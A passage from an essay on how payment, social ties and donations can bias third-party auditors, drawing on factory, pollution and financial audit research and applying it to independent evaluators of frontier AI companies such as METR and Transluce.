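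Some ordinary features of the audit team mattered about as much as payment. All-female teams listed about 6 per cent more violations than all-male teams. Teams that included someone who had audited the factory before listed 4 per cent fewer violations, about half the effect of payment. Familiarity, like money, can therefore make an auditor lenient, which is relevant to evaluators who refuse fees but return to the same company year after year.

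The count may understate the harm from lenient audits, because a poorly stocked first-aid box and a locked emergency exit each add one violation. Auditors told Human Rights Watch about requests to delete findings, or to pass on the more serious ones orally or by separate email. If auditors leave out the worst violation and keep six minor ones, the total only falls from seven to six.

The effect may have been so much smaller than in Gujarat because the brands usually decided which factories to audit, read the reports and could stop buying from a bad supplier. An auditing firm that wanted more work had to satisfy the brand even when the factory paid. In Gujarat, the regulator distrusted the audits so much that it reviewed them mostly as a formality, so the plant was the only customer who cared about a report.

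### Honest auditors and convenient conclusions

Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) argue in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* that most biased auditors believe what they sign. Their account, which they call moral seduction, treats deliberate corruption as the exception. The simple model, by contrast, assumes that the auditor knows about a problem and decides whether to hide it.

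Payment can bias how an auditor reads the evidence. People with a stake in a conclusion tend to accept evidence that supports it and examine contrary evidence more critically. Suppose Tallis's auditor sees the safeguards fail in other languages and asks whether bad translations of the test prompts caused the failures. If the auditor never asks whether the English prompts were too easy, the report will be biased even if every question the auditor asks is sensible.

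Bias can also grow from year to year. In an example from Moore and colleagues, an auditor lets a borderline practice pass in the first year. In the second year the client goes slightly further, and objecting would mean admitting that the first decision was wrong. By the third year the auditor is approving a clear violation, and by the fourth the auditor and client are covering it up together. Moore and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis about how Arthur Andersen came to approve the accounts of Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001.

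The timing of rewards and penalties makes the bias worse. An auditor who objects will immediately disappoint people they work with every day and may lose income, while staying quiet carries only some chance of disgrace, perhaps years later. People often gamble to avoid a certain loss, so an auditor might keep quiet even when reporting has the better expected outcome in the simple model.

Auditors can't see their own bias, so good intentions don't remove it. Penalties for lying deter auditors who know they are lying, but not those who sincerely believe a convenient conclusion. In 2000 an accounting industry representative told the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American markets regulator, "We would never be influenced by our own personal financial well being," and may well have believed it. Investigators may find no incriminating email even if the bias is real, because the auditor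 was unaware of it.

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested this on 139 auditors at one of the four largest accounting firms. The auditors read five invented cases for which accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half were told to imagine that the company had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. Those who imagined being hired by the company approved its accounts 29 per cent of the time, against 21 per cent for the other half. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.037), and years of experience did not affect the auditors' answers.

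No fees, future work or lawsuits were at stake, so an auditor following the simple model would have had no reason to favour anybody. The participants were also on their guard, because they had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, which had shut down after a criminal conviction, and the consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias". In further experiments, people who were not auditors played advisers to buyers or sellers of a company. Their private estimates of its value were biased even though the researchers paid them extra for accuracy.

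Investors may not be a neutral comparison, however, because they might prefer an auditor who is too cautious. Some of the eight-point gap could therefore be harshness towards the company. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) reports an experiment in which investors' positions in a company biased the ratings they paid for, though less so when the investor base was more sophisticated. Changing who pays can therefore change the direction of the bias without removing it. An insurer that paid for Tallis's audit might welcome findings that justified a higher premium.

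The experiment also gives little support to the strongest version of the theory. *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence* concludes that auditors cannot be impartial under the arrangements they work in in the United States. But auditors who imagined working for the company still rejected its accounts 71 per cent of the time, which is too often for impartiality to be called impossible, although the cases were designed to push the limits of accepted practice.

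Real work often puts more pressure on auditors than a questionnaire does. Smith School of Business' *Auditors Dilemma* describes a study in which very experienced auditors examined aggressive accounting less closely when the client pressured them. Pressure from their own firm had a similar effect. An audit organisation that wants honest reports therefore has to protect its staff from pressure by its own managers as well as by the client.

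### The case for letting the client pay

An auditor's main asset is its credibility, because an opinion that nobody believes is useless to the client. *An empirical analysis of changes in the relative timeliness* describes how people have used this argument to defend rating agencies, saying that the agencies' business depends so heavily on investors' trust that no single fee should be worth risking it.

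The argument is strongest for a large firm. Suppose an auditor has 1,000 equally valuable clients. If it reports a problem, it has a 50 per cent chance of losing one client, an average loss of half a client. If it hides the problem and somebody finds out, it loses a fifth of its business, or 200 clients. The auditor therefore loses less on average by reporting the problem if the chance of exposure is above 0.25 per cent.

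But the firm's interests may not match those of the individual auditor. Moore and colleagues point out that a partner's career can depend on one or two accounts even when the firm's survival doesn't. Studies of whether bigger audit firms are better at resisting pressure from clients have been inconclusive. *An empirical analysis of changes in the relative timeliness* notes that, despite the reputation argument, several papers have found that the way rating agencies charge affects their ratings.

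Even in Gujarat, some auditors did good work. *What Does Reputation Buy?* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that better auditors seemed to earn more, although the estimates were imprecise, and that their clients suffered fewer costly penalties. This partly supports the defence, since clients seemed to pay more for a good reputation. But the researchers suggest a less flattering explanation, that these auditors used their reputation to shield selected clients from the regulator.

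Auditors are also deterred from approving false accounts because investors can sue them, but how strong this deterrent is depends on the law. In 1995 the United States limited what an accounting firm generally had to pay in a securities fraud case to its own share of the damages. Before that, it could owe the whole amount. Lawsuits also come late and only in the worst cases, whereas an auditor faces the client's displeasure as soon as it delivers the draft report.

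Research on financial auditors' fees doesn't settle the question. By 1999 the largest accounting firms earned 66 per cent of their revenue from services other than auditing, so a tough audit could cost them profitable consulting work. Moore and colleagues cite three studies in which high consulting fees appeared to bias auditors, and six that cast doubt on this. These studies mostly compare clients who pay their auditors more with clients who pay them less. Since the client pays in every case, even a clear finding that higher fees have no effect would not show that client payment is harmless. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that there is only indirect evidence on whether clients' power to hire and fire auditors lowers audit quality.

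A client-paid audit can also be useful even if it is somewhat lenient. Auditors often persuade a company to correct its accounts before publication, so a clean opinion may mean that the auditor already had the errors fixed. Factory auditors still listed almost six violations per visit when the factory paid. They listed 2.8 fewer violations by a factory's fourth audit than at its first, which suggests that factories fixed some of the problems, although auditors may also have become more lenient. Sometimes the realistic alternative to a client-paid audit is no audit, because everyone who benefits from one would rather somebody else paid.

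*Information Acquisition and Rating Agencies*, a theoretical paper, argues that regulators' reliance on credit ratings has probably distorted them more than who pays for them has. Once a rule rewards a high rating, companies want one even if it tells nobody anything. In the paper's model, payment by the rated company is efficient if the results have to be disclosed, but otherwise the information is systematically distorted. This defence of client payment therefore supports confidential audits less than audits whose findings must be disclosed.

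### What changes when the client is an AI company

None of these studies covered AI audits, so we can only guess the size of any bias there. Conditions in AI auditing are mostly less favourable than in accounting.

Few companies build frontier AI, which weakens the reputation argument. Suppose an auditor has five equally valuable clients instead of 1,000. Reporting a problem still loses it half a client on average, but if exposure for hiding the problem loses it a fifth of its business, that is now only one client. Reporting is then more profitable only if the chance of exposure exceeds 50 per cent, instead of 0.25 per cent. If exposure would lose the auditor all five clients, the threshold falls to 10 per cent, which is still high. Reporting could also lose it more than one client, because the other four companies may hear that the auditor is difficult and choose somebody else.

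Duflo and colleagues note that concentrated markets can give auditors better incentives, because a large auditor has more reputation to protect. In frontier AI, however, the concentration is among clients, which gives them bargaining power. Duflo and colleagues are also wary of relying on concentration, since recent American history suggests that, without regulatory oversight, reporting can be unreliable even in very concentrated markets.

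New standards leave more room for unconscious bias. A pollution auditor in Gujarat compares a reading with a legal limit, and a second person can repeat the measurement. An AI auditor may have to decide whether a company's evidence "adequately" supports a claim that a model is unlikely to act against its developers. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman chose accounting cases without a clear answer for their experiment, and AI auditors face many similarly unclear cases in their ordinary work. The small, sincere bias of the accountants may therefore be a better guide to AI audits than the large-scale faking of readings in Gujarat.

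An auditor's errors are much more likely to be exposed in some findings than in others. If an auditor wrongly reports that Tallis's safeguards work in every language, users will probably find the failure soon after release. If it wrongly reports that a model used only inside Tallis is safe, outsiders may never be able to check. A wrong judgement about a small risk of catastrophe may also look right for years because the catastrophe hasn't happened.

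The auditor's potential loss is also limited. A missed problem could cause billions of dollars of damage, but a small audit organisation can lose only what it owns plus its insurance cover. Raising the legal penalty beyond that amount does not increase the potential loss.

Random rechecks would be possible for some AI findings. A second team could rerun a sample of the 400 prompts that Tallis's auditor used, much as the engineering colleges repeated pollution readings. Rechecking a judgement about the whole company would be slower and more expensive, because the second team would need the same confidential access and time to understand the company. Duflo and colleagues similarly suggest that assigning a financial auditor to a client for more than a year may work better, because learning the client's books takes so long.

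METR and Transluce avoid the direct conflict of interest by refusing payment for their evaluations. Their arrangements also weaken one argument for client payment, since METR saw a great deal of Anthropic's private data without charging a fee. A company will evidently share secrets under a confidentiality agreement alone. But unpaid auditors still depend on the company for access, and the hope of being invited back gives them a reason to be lenient. For an organisation that exists to study frontier models, future access may matter as much as future fees.

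## What does independence require of an AI auditor?

An evaluator that refuses a company's fee can still hold shares in it, want a job there or have close friends on its staff. Accountants, who have worked on these problems for decades, distinguish two kinds of independence. An auditor is independent in fact if no tie biases its judgement. It is independent in appearance if a reasonable outsider who knew about all its ties would not expect them to bias it.

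An auditor can be independent without appearing so, or appear independent without being so. Suppose the person leading the audit of Tallis, a fictional AI company, is married to a Tallis engineer but reports every fault regardless. The audit is independent in fact, but readers can't know that and will reasonably discount it. Another auditor might have no visible ties to Tallis but be hoping for a job there. Nobody can inspect an auditor's state of mind, so professional rules mostly restrict visible ties. These restrictions also help when auditors don't realize they are biased.

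METR applies a version of the appearance test to its own staff. Under its policy, quoted in Joe Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), staff must write down every potential conflict in full. They then ask whether a reasonable person with no connection to METR would have "materially less trust" in the assessment after reading the list. Bak-Coleman, who studies collective behaviour, thinks many evaluators would fail this test. One difficulty is that METR's own staff have to guess how an outsider would react.

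### Six threats

The international code of ethics for accountants lists five threats to independence: self-interest, self-review, advocacy, familiarity and intimidation.

Self-interest covers anything the auditor stands to gain or lose from its conclusion, including fees, shares and job prospects. Anthropic accepts part of this in its criteria, under which evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate.

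A self-review threat arises when auditors must judge their own earlier work. METR's *November 2025 Progress Report* (2025) says that METR was helping AI companies develop their frontier safety policies, which set out how the companies will handle dangerous abilities. If METR later audits one of these companies for safety, it may be slow to conclude that the policy it helped develop was badly designed.

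Advocacy means promoting the client's cause. If Tallis's auditor told legislators that Tallis's safeguards made a new law unnecessary, the auditor would be embarrassed to report the following year that they had failed.

Of the threats to its independence, METR is most open about familiarity. It has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre, Constellation, with some of those employees. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR would probably have to withdraw if it were held to the legal standard for accountants, who may not audit people they have lived with or dated. METR's disclosure doesn't show whether it would fail that standard, because "strong social ties" could describe old classmates as well as housemates.

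Intimidation includes threats to sue the auditor, dismiss it or complain to its managers. A small nonprofit auditor could lose a year's budget defending itself against even a hopeless lawsuit from a frontier AI company.

AI auditors also depend on companies for access to the systems they audit. Financial auditors barely face this problem because the law requires listed companies to have an auditor, so a company that dismisses one has to hire another and open its books again. An AI company that dismisses a voluntary evaluator can often carry on without one. Anthropic says evaluators should not depend on it operationally, but anyone who studies unreleased models on a company's own systems depends on that company for future access.

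### Enron and the rules that followed

Most of these threats were present in Arthur Andersen's work for Enron. In 2000 Andersen earned $25 million for auditing Enron and $27 million for other services. It had also done internal audit work for the company, and many of Enron's finance staff had worked at Andersen. When Carl Bass, an Andersen specialist in accounting rules, objected to some of Enron's accounting, Enron complained about him and Andersen took him off Enron matters. In February 2001 senior partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client. They noted that its fees could reach $100 million a year and decided to keep it. Enron filed for bankruptcy that December.

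Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which addressed several of the threats separately. Audit firms may no longer sell their audit clients bookkeeping, internal auditing, financial system design and certain other services. This reduces the threats of both self-interest and self-review. The partner who leads an audit must hand it over after five years, which limits familiarity. If a company hires a member of its audit team as chief executive or for a senior finance post, the audit firm generally can't audit that company for a year.

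The act also moved the job of hiring, paying and overseeing the auditor from managers to a committee of independent directors. Finally, it created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets standards for auditors of listed companies, inspects their work and can punish them. Compulsory fees fund the PCAOB, so a company or auditor can't cut its funding in response to an unwelcome inspection.

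Under Congress's reforms, companies still pay their own auditors, and the reforms rely on independent directors and outside inspectors to limit the conflict of interest this creates. An independent board committee at an AI company might similarly choose and defend an evaluator, though its members would need to be independent of the managers in practice.

### Did inspecting the auditors work?

Some of the best evidence comes from foreign companies listed in the United States, because some countries blocked PCAOB inspectors from visiting their auditors. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compared auditors that inspectors could visit with auditors they could not. Auditors open to inspection more often warned that a client might not survive, more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' controls, and allowed less manipulation of earnings. The threat of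 inspection seems to have made them tougher. However, these are indirect measures of audit quality, and an auditor can also issue too many warnings.

DeFond and Lennox (2017), in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, found that audit firms issued more adverse opinions about clients' financial controls after inspectors identified more deficiencies in their audits of those controls. The firms did so for clients whose accounts contained errors, so they were probably not just protecting themselves by criticising everybody. They also charged higher fees, which suggests that they did more work.

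Audit quality remains uneven despite inspection. Inspectors at the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) found that auditors lacked enough evidence for their opinions in 46 per cent of the audits the inspectors reviewed in 2023 and 39 per cent in 2024. The board picks many audits because they look risky, so these rates overstate how common the problem is across all audits. The inspectors also had an independence problem. The accounting firm KPMG hired former PCAOB staff, obtained confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect, and reworked some of those audits. In 2019, KPMG agreed to pay $50 million to settle charges that included this misconduct. An overseer of AI auditors would therefore need rules about which jobs its inspectors can take after they leave.

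The board's position has become less secure. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish it and give its work to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), but the Senate dropped the measure. The board's chair left that July at the request of the SEC's chairman. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (September 2026) still cited financial auditing, with its "independent board with government oversight", as an example for AI.

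### AEF-1, clause by clause

AI evaluators have no equivalent of Sarbanes-Oxley, but they have written a voluntary standard, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations* (AEF-1). The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of twelve research organisations, published it in December 2025. Transluce's *Governance* page says that Transluce founded and chairs the forum, and METR staff contributed to the standard. The evaluators were therefore writing their own rules, as American accountants largely did before 2002.

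Section 2.2, on control, requires that the company under evaluation did not exercise "organizational or financial control over the evaluator." This rules out Tallis owning its auditor. It doesn't expressly rule out ownership by a rival, as Bak-Coleman points out in his follow-up, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026). A competitor that controlled Tallis's auditor might welcome a harsh report, or might go easy on Tallis in the hope that Tallis's evaluators would do the same for it.

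Bak-Coleman's real example is Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four assessors, in which Anthropic invested in April 2025. He acknowledges that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, and his argument depends on Anthropic still holding the stake. If it does, another part of AEF-1 requires Goodfire to disclose the stake. The example shows a gap in the clause on control, but not that Anthropic has influenced Goodfire's work. The American Heart Association and American College of Cardiology handle such ties more strictly. An expert with a tie to a competing manufacturer may join their discussion of a treatment but can't vote on related recommendations.

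The forum's later open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), forbids any reward that depends on the findings. It allows flat fees, which still give the evaluator a reason to want the next contract. The letter also says evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the company. This condition resembles the Sarbanes-Oxley ban on selling other services but is less exact about which business is ruled out.

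The letter also calls for full editorial control, with only time-limited redactions to protect specified interests such as intellectual property, security and individual privacy. METR accepted looser terms at Anthropic, which protected METR's conclusions but not the evidence for them. "Editorial control" can therefore mean control over the conclusions alone or over the evidence as well.

Section 2.3 of AEF-1 requires evaluators to publish a conflict-of-interest policy and follow it. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* is an example of such a policy. Transluce refuses money that would give a funder editorial control or put a subject off limits. It may accept payment for evaluations if it discloses this, but had not done any paid evaluations by November 2026. The organisation holds no shares in AI developers. Staff can't evaluate a developer's systems if they work for that developer,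 or if they, their spouse or a dependant have a significant financial interest in it.

Section 2.4 requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts clearly. One question on the accompanying checklist is whether any evaluation staff "simultaneously work for" the company under evaluation or a direct competitor. Somebody who left Tallis on Friday and began auditing it on Monday could truthfully answer no. Bak-Coleman thinks this is a glaring omission, because conflict policies elsewhere normally cover the recent past. The scientific journal PNAS, for example, asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

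He found two cases in which the missing look-back period mattered. A METR researcher who had recently left OpenAI worked on the spring report, which covered OpenAI among other companies, but the report's AEF-1 checklist did not mention the researcher's earlier job. A co-author of a Transluce report that evaluated OpenAI's model GPT-4o had previously consulted for OpenAI and was listed as a contributor to the company's own safety document for that model. The second case also raises a self-review threat, though how serious it is depends on what the consultant did. Both researchers' earlier work was public, so a determined reader could have found it, but a checklist is meant to save readers from having to investigate every author.

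While METR was assessing Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, one of its evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR accurately answered no to the checklist question about simultaneous employment, which did not cover possible future jobs. Bak-Coleman's source for the talks is METR's own disclosure section, so METR did tell readers about the conflict. This counts in METR's favour, and suggests that the general duty to disclose can reveal conflicts that the specific questions miss.

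The arrangement still isn't a good one. American accounting rules require an auditor who starts discussing a job with a client to tell the audit firm and leave the audit team until the matter is settled. METR's team was small, and losing a member midway would have hurt the work. That makes the decision to keep the person on the team easier to understand, but on such a small team, the person in talks may also have had more influence than one member of a large audit team would.

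Evaluators' use of AEF-1 makes it easier to criticise, because a reader can compare METR's answers with the questions and find the gaps, as Bak-Coleman did. People involved in the project responded to his first article by pointing him to AEF-1, and he published his criticism of it on 3 December. Adding a look-back period, a question about job talks and a limit on control by competitors would take a few lines, but it is harder to say what an evaluator should do about its donors.

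### Donors with a stake in the result

Transluce received 38 per cent of its 2025 revenue from people whose employers it might evaluate: 32 per cent from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6 per cent from those of OpenAI employees. It received nothing directly from either company.

An unrestricted donation from an employee threatens an auditor's independence much less than a fee from the employer. The employee can't normally grant or refuse access, and may have donated because they think the company needs better scrutiny. But such donors often own shares in the company, and a damaging report could make them poorer. If Anthropic's shares fell sharply, Transluce might lose donations even if no donor was angry with it.

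The 38 per cent figure also leaves out some relevant money, because Transluce counts only donors who worked for a developer when they gave. This excludes founders who had just left, outside investors, and charities funded by either. Bak-Coleman argues that this indirect money matters because wealthy people invest in AI companies and also fund the charities that support evaluators. His diagram shows how closely the field is linked, but these links are not evidence that a funder changed a finding. He says he used AI extensively to build the diagram, and he invites corrections.

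He asks how people would feel about an oil-industry watchdog if oil investors funded the charity behind it. That is a fair question about how such funding looks. A charity between the donor and the evaluator may stop the donor from interfering directly, but the evaluator still knows where its money comes from.

Critics also worry about bias in the other direction. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some evaluators have been attacked for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to wherever they will do the most good. Many of its members think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. An evaluator they fund might therefore overstate a danger, while one with friends and donors inside AI companies might understate it. The same organisation can be suspected of both biases, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel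 out, because they may affect different questions. For example, an evaluator might be too worried about AI in general but too trusting of one company's managers.

METR's published criticisms of Anthropic are some evidence that its ties to the company have not stopped it from reporting unwelcome findings. They are weaker evidence of how an evaluator decides what to investigate, or which doubtful cases it lets pass. People outside the evaluator's social circle would be better able to notice assumptions it shares with the company.

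### Disclosure and its side effects

Disclosure is the easiest remedy and the one AEF-1 uses most. Brundage and colleagues would require disclosure of financial relationships. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes a standard template for reporting the context of an evaluation, which would at least make conflicts of interest easier to find and compare.

An experiment in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) suggests that disclosing a conflict of interest can make advice worse. Volunteers guessed the value of jars of coins that they saw only briefly and from a distance, with suggestions from advisers who had a closer look. The guessers earned more for being accurate, but some advisers earned more if the guess was high.

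| Adviser's incentive | Average suggestion | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Paid for accuracy | About $16 | About $14 |
| Paid for high guesses, not disclosed | About $20 | About $17 |
| Paid for high guesses, disclosed | About $24 | About $18 |

When the conflict was disclosed, advisers exaggerated by about $4 more. Guessers discounted the advice too little, so their guesses were higher than if they had not known about the conflict. The researchers suggest that advisers expected a discount and inflated their figures to compensate, or felt freer to exaggerate once they had warned people.

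METR's readers face a similar problem. They know that one evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic, but they don't know whether to adjust METR's estimate by 2 or 20 per cent, or in which direction. The experiment doesn't show that evaluators would exaggerate as the advisers did, because professional evaluators work in teams, publish under their own names and can lose their reputations.

Disclosure also works better when people can avoid the conflict. In later experiments reported in *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014), advisers who had to disclose conflicts were more likely to avoid them. A rule requiring evaluators to disclose job negotiations publicly might lead some to postpone them. It would do much less about a conflict they can't easily avoid, such as a field-wide shortage of donors whose wealth doesn't come from AI.

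### Waiting periods and fee caps

Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors, in either direction. A wait before auditing a former employer reduces the risks of familiarity and self-review. It does little about self-interest if the person keeps the company's shares, so the cooling-off period also needs a rule on selling them.

A required wait before auditors can join a company they have audited makes a future job there less valuable, so they have less reason to please the company now. But it also makes auditing a less attractive career. A researcher might refuse to join an audit organisation at a lower salary if doing so ruled out jobs at frontier companies for two years after leaving. The organisation could pay people during the wait, though that would be expensive for a nonprofit. A narrower rule, covering only the companies a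 person had recently audited, would leave more jobs open.

Fee caps limit how much an auditor depends on one client. Under the international accounting code, an audit firm generally has to give up a listed client whose fees have exceeded 15 per cent of the firm's total for five years in a row. An AI auditor whose clients all paid the same amount would need at least seven to stay under 15 per cent, and there may not be seven frontier companies willing to hire it. It could make up the difference with work for banks, hospitals and other businesses that use AI, as long as it maintained the expertise needed for frontier models.

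The 15 per cent rule doesn't cover donations, but as a rough comparison, Anthropic employees supplied more than twice that share of Transluce's revenue. *Toward a Better Evaluations Ecosystem* suggests a more flexible principle, that no evaluator should depend critically on one funder or give AI companies seats on its board. An evaluator could apply the same principle to groups of donors whose fortunes depend on the same company.

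### Who holds the money and assigns the auditor?

Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier companies pay into a common fund, so no company would pay its own evaluator directly. But the plan would have the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, set up the fund and provide the initial money. Evaluators might then fear offending the whole industry instead of one client. An independent board and contributions fixed for several years would reduce that risk.

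Public money would remove the companies' control over payment, but it would expose auditors to political pressure. A government that favoured a company, or wanted to punish it, could cut the auditor's budget or replace the auditor. Insurers and philanthropists have their own interests too, so a mixture of funders is probably safer than searching for one with no stake.

Changing who pays the auditor does little if the company still chooses the auditor. The Federation of American Scientists therefore proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors and match them to audits, funded by fees from companies that opt in. This is close to the random assignment in the Gujarat experiment, and it would protect auditors as long as companies could reject candidates only for good reason.

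The proposal's main weakness is that companies can stay out. A company that expects to do badly has the most reason to choose a friendlier evaluator or none, and the clearinghouse then loses its fee. Brundage and colleagues suggest writing audits into government procurement, which would give companies that want public contracts a reason to join. A compulsory fee like the PCAOB's would be more reliable but would probably require legislation.

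Political control is another difficulty. The federation points out that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies, and it expects more partisan influence on them. It presents the clearinghouse as a way to distance expert oversight from this pressure. But the government would still supervise the clearinghouse directly, so an administration that wanted a particular auditor could try to influence who got accredited. Publishing the assignment rules and choosing at random among qualified auditors would make interference easier to spot.

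The clearinghouse should not reassign auditors too often, because each new team has to learn how the company works. A fixed term of two or three years, which the company could not shorten, would preserve some of that knowledge without giving the auditor an indefinite reason to please the company.

### Licences and liability

Accreditation tests whether auditors are competent and gives someone the power to exclude them if they behave badly. Brundage and colleagues propose a programme with different levels and specialities, under an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. The government would approve this body's standards, and the body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The threat of losing accreditation can deter even an auditor with too few assets to fear a large lawsuit.

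Liability is still useful against auditors who lie or skip work they claim to have done. It works less well for judgements about uncertain risks, because an auditor who feared being sued over every mistaken forecast might write a report too vague for anyone to prove wrong. Courts can deal with this by asking whether the auditor followed accepted practice, but AI auditors first need to agree on what that is.

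Accreditation can come too early. If the tests reward paperwork, they will exclude capable newcomers and admit large consultancies that are good at paperwork. Britain chose a gradual approach. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) set out plans for a consortium to write a voluntary code of ethics and a description of the skills auditors need, as a basis for later professional certification or registration. It also announced an £11 million innovation fund.

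The roadmap counts more than 524 companies in Britain's AI assurance market, worth about £1.01 billion in 2024, but says that third-party firms make up a relatively small part of it. Many of the others sell tools or help companies check themselves, so the total is a poor guide to how many organisations could audit a frontier company. The roadmap, which the previous government published, contained no binding independence rules. A code of ethics may still help, because an auditor's employees could cite it when a manager asks them to soften a finding.

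Stricter oversight will probably reduce the number of auditors at first. DeFond and Lennox (2011), in *The Effect of SOX on Small Auditor Exits and Audit Quality*, found that more than 600 small auditors left the market after Sarbanes-Oxley. They were generally worse than those that stayed, so their departure improved audits. Accounting could lose them because thousands of trained accountants remained. Frontier AI auditing could lose far fewer before it ran short of auditors.

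### Too few outsiders

Much of what an auditor needs to know about training a frontier model is secret, so people learn it mainly by working at a frontier company. Miles Brundage, who led the paper that recommends cooling-off periods, worked at OpenAI until October 2024. If the field turned PNAS's 48-month disclosure window into a ban on auditing former employers, he could not audit OpenAI until October 2028, when most of what he knew about its systems would be out of date.

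To see the trade-off, suppose that Tallis has a serious fault, and that the auditor has to both recognise it and report it. The figures are invented:

| Team | Recognises the fault | Reports it if recognised | Fault reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Former Tallis staff | 80% | 60% | 48% |
| People with no industry experience | 40% | 95% | 38% |
| Former staff of other AI companies, led by an outsider | 70% | 85% | about 60% |

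With these figures, banning former Tallis staff makes the audit worse if their replacements are complete outsiders, but better if the auditor can recruit from other companies. The outsiders would have to recognise the fault just over half the time to match the former staff. Training could help them reach that rate, especially for problems that don't require inside knowledge, such as a missing test record or a safety claim that doesn't follow from its evidence.

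Mixed teams have their own conflicts of interest, since an engineer from a rival company may hold its shares. Requiring team members to sell their shares in all frontier companies would address this better than banning anyone who has ever worked at one. The team's leader should have no recent ties to any of these companies, and former Tallis employees could explain its systems to the auditors without helping to write the conclusions.

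Some safeguards need hardly any extra people. An evaluator can take anyone in job talks off the work, as accountants do, and ask the rest for look-back disclosures. It can also invite an outsider who takes no money from AI companies or their staff to challenge the draft report. Longer bans should wait until there are enough trained people to replace those they exclude. Governments and universities could speed this up by funding auditors' training and paying them salaries that don't depend on AI wealth.

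## When is an audit only for show?

An auditor with no ties to a company can still produce a worthless audit if the company picks an easy question or nobody acts on the answer. Critics call this accountability theatre, meaning a procedure that looks like oversight but can't change what the company does. When a company uses such a procedure to gain trust it hasn't earned, they call it audit-washing.

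### The argument and where it came from

Written out in steps, the critique runs as follows:

1. People trust a company more when they hear that an outsider has audited it.
2. Few of them can tell a demanding audit from an easy one.
3. The company usually influences what the auditor examines, what evidence it gets and what the public reads.
4. So the company can arrange an audit that brings trust but has little chance of producing bad news.
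5. People who feel reassured push less for stronger checks, such as inspections or new laws.
6. An easy audit can therefore leave the public worse off than no audit.

The earlier example used 100 companies like Tallis, the invented AI company. Capable auditors who could announce redactions cut the chance that a clean report hid a serious problem from 20 per cent to about 5. An easy audit that passes all 100 companies leaves that chance at 20 per cent, but a reader who mistakes it for a demanding audit will think the chance is about 5 per cent and trust the company more than the audit justifies.

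The argument is weakest in its claims about how people react. Most users never hear about a company's audits, so the reassurance matters mainly when it reaches regulators, legislators or large customers.

Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, gave the critique its best-known form in *The Audit Society* (1997), which tried to explain why auditing had spread in Britain from company accounts to hospitals, schools and universities. An auditor can't easily measure whether a university teaches well, but can check whether it has a procedure for monitoring its teaching and follows it. Power argued that audits like this mostly reassure people. The university learns to keep records that suit the auditor, which may not improve the teaching. When an audited organisation fails, people often demand more auditing without asking whether the earlier audits worked.

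Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu applied this worry to algorithms in *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* (2022). They argued that a badly designed audit may be meaningless, or may even excuse the harm it was supposed to prevent. They wanted anyone proposing an audit to specify who would conduct it, what it would cover, why, and by what standard. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, similarly argue that internal auditing easily becomes "safety-washing", and that external auditing needs credible standards, which industry can't write for itself.

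By September 2026, legislators and companies were proposing many schemes for outside assessment, including private bodies that would certify models. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, published that month by the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American digital-rights group, warns that a badly built system could miss the most important causes of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or "do more to protect AI companies than people." Miranda Bogen and her co-authors give the example of New York City's law on hiring software, which they think was too narrow to change much. A certificate could protect a company more than the public if, for instance, it helped the company defeat lawsuits without making the product safer.

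### PwC's assessments of Facebook

In 2011, Facebook settled with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection regulator, which had accused it of deceiving users about their privacy. The resulting order required Facebook to run a privacy programme and have an independent professional assess it every two years. Facebook hired and paid the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) to do the assessments.

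PwC's initial assessment covered the 180 days up to February 2013. According to the covering letter from Facebook (2013), a team of thirteen spent fifteen weeks at the company's headquarters and held more than 65 meetings. PwC concluded that the privacy controls were working with "sufficient effectiveness" to give reasonable assurance that users' information was protected.

PwC's opinion covered less than it seemed to, and Facebook had largely written the standard that it passed. Facebook's managers drew up the privacy criteria and controls, using principles published by accountants' professional bodies as a guide, and then asserted that the programme met those criteria. PwC tested the controls and gave its opinion on that assertion, which did not cover whether Facebook was obeying privacy law. Accountants often work this way, and PwC did examine evidence as well as asking managers.

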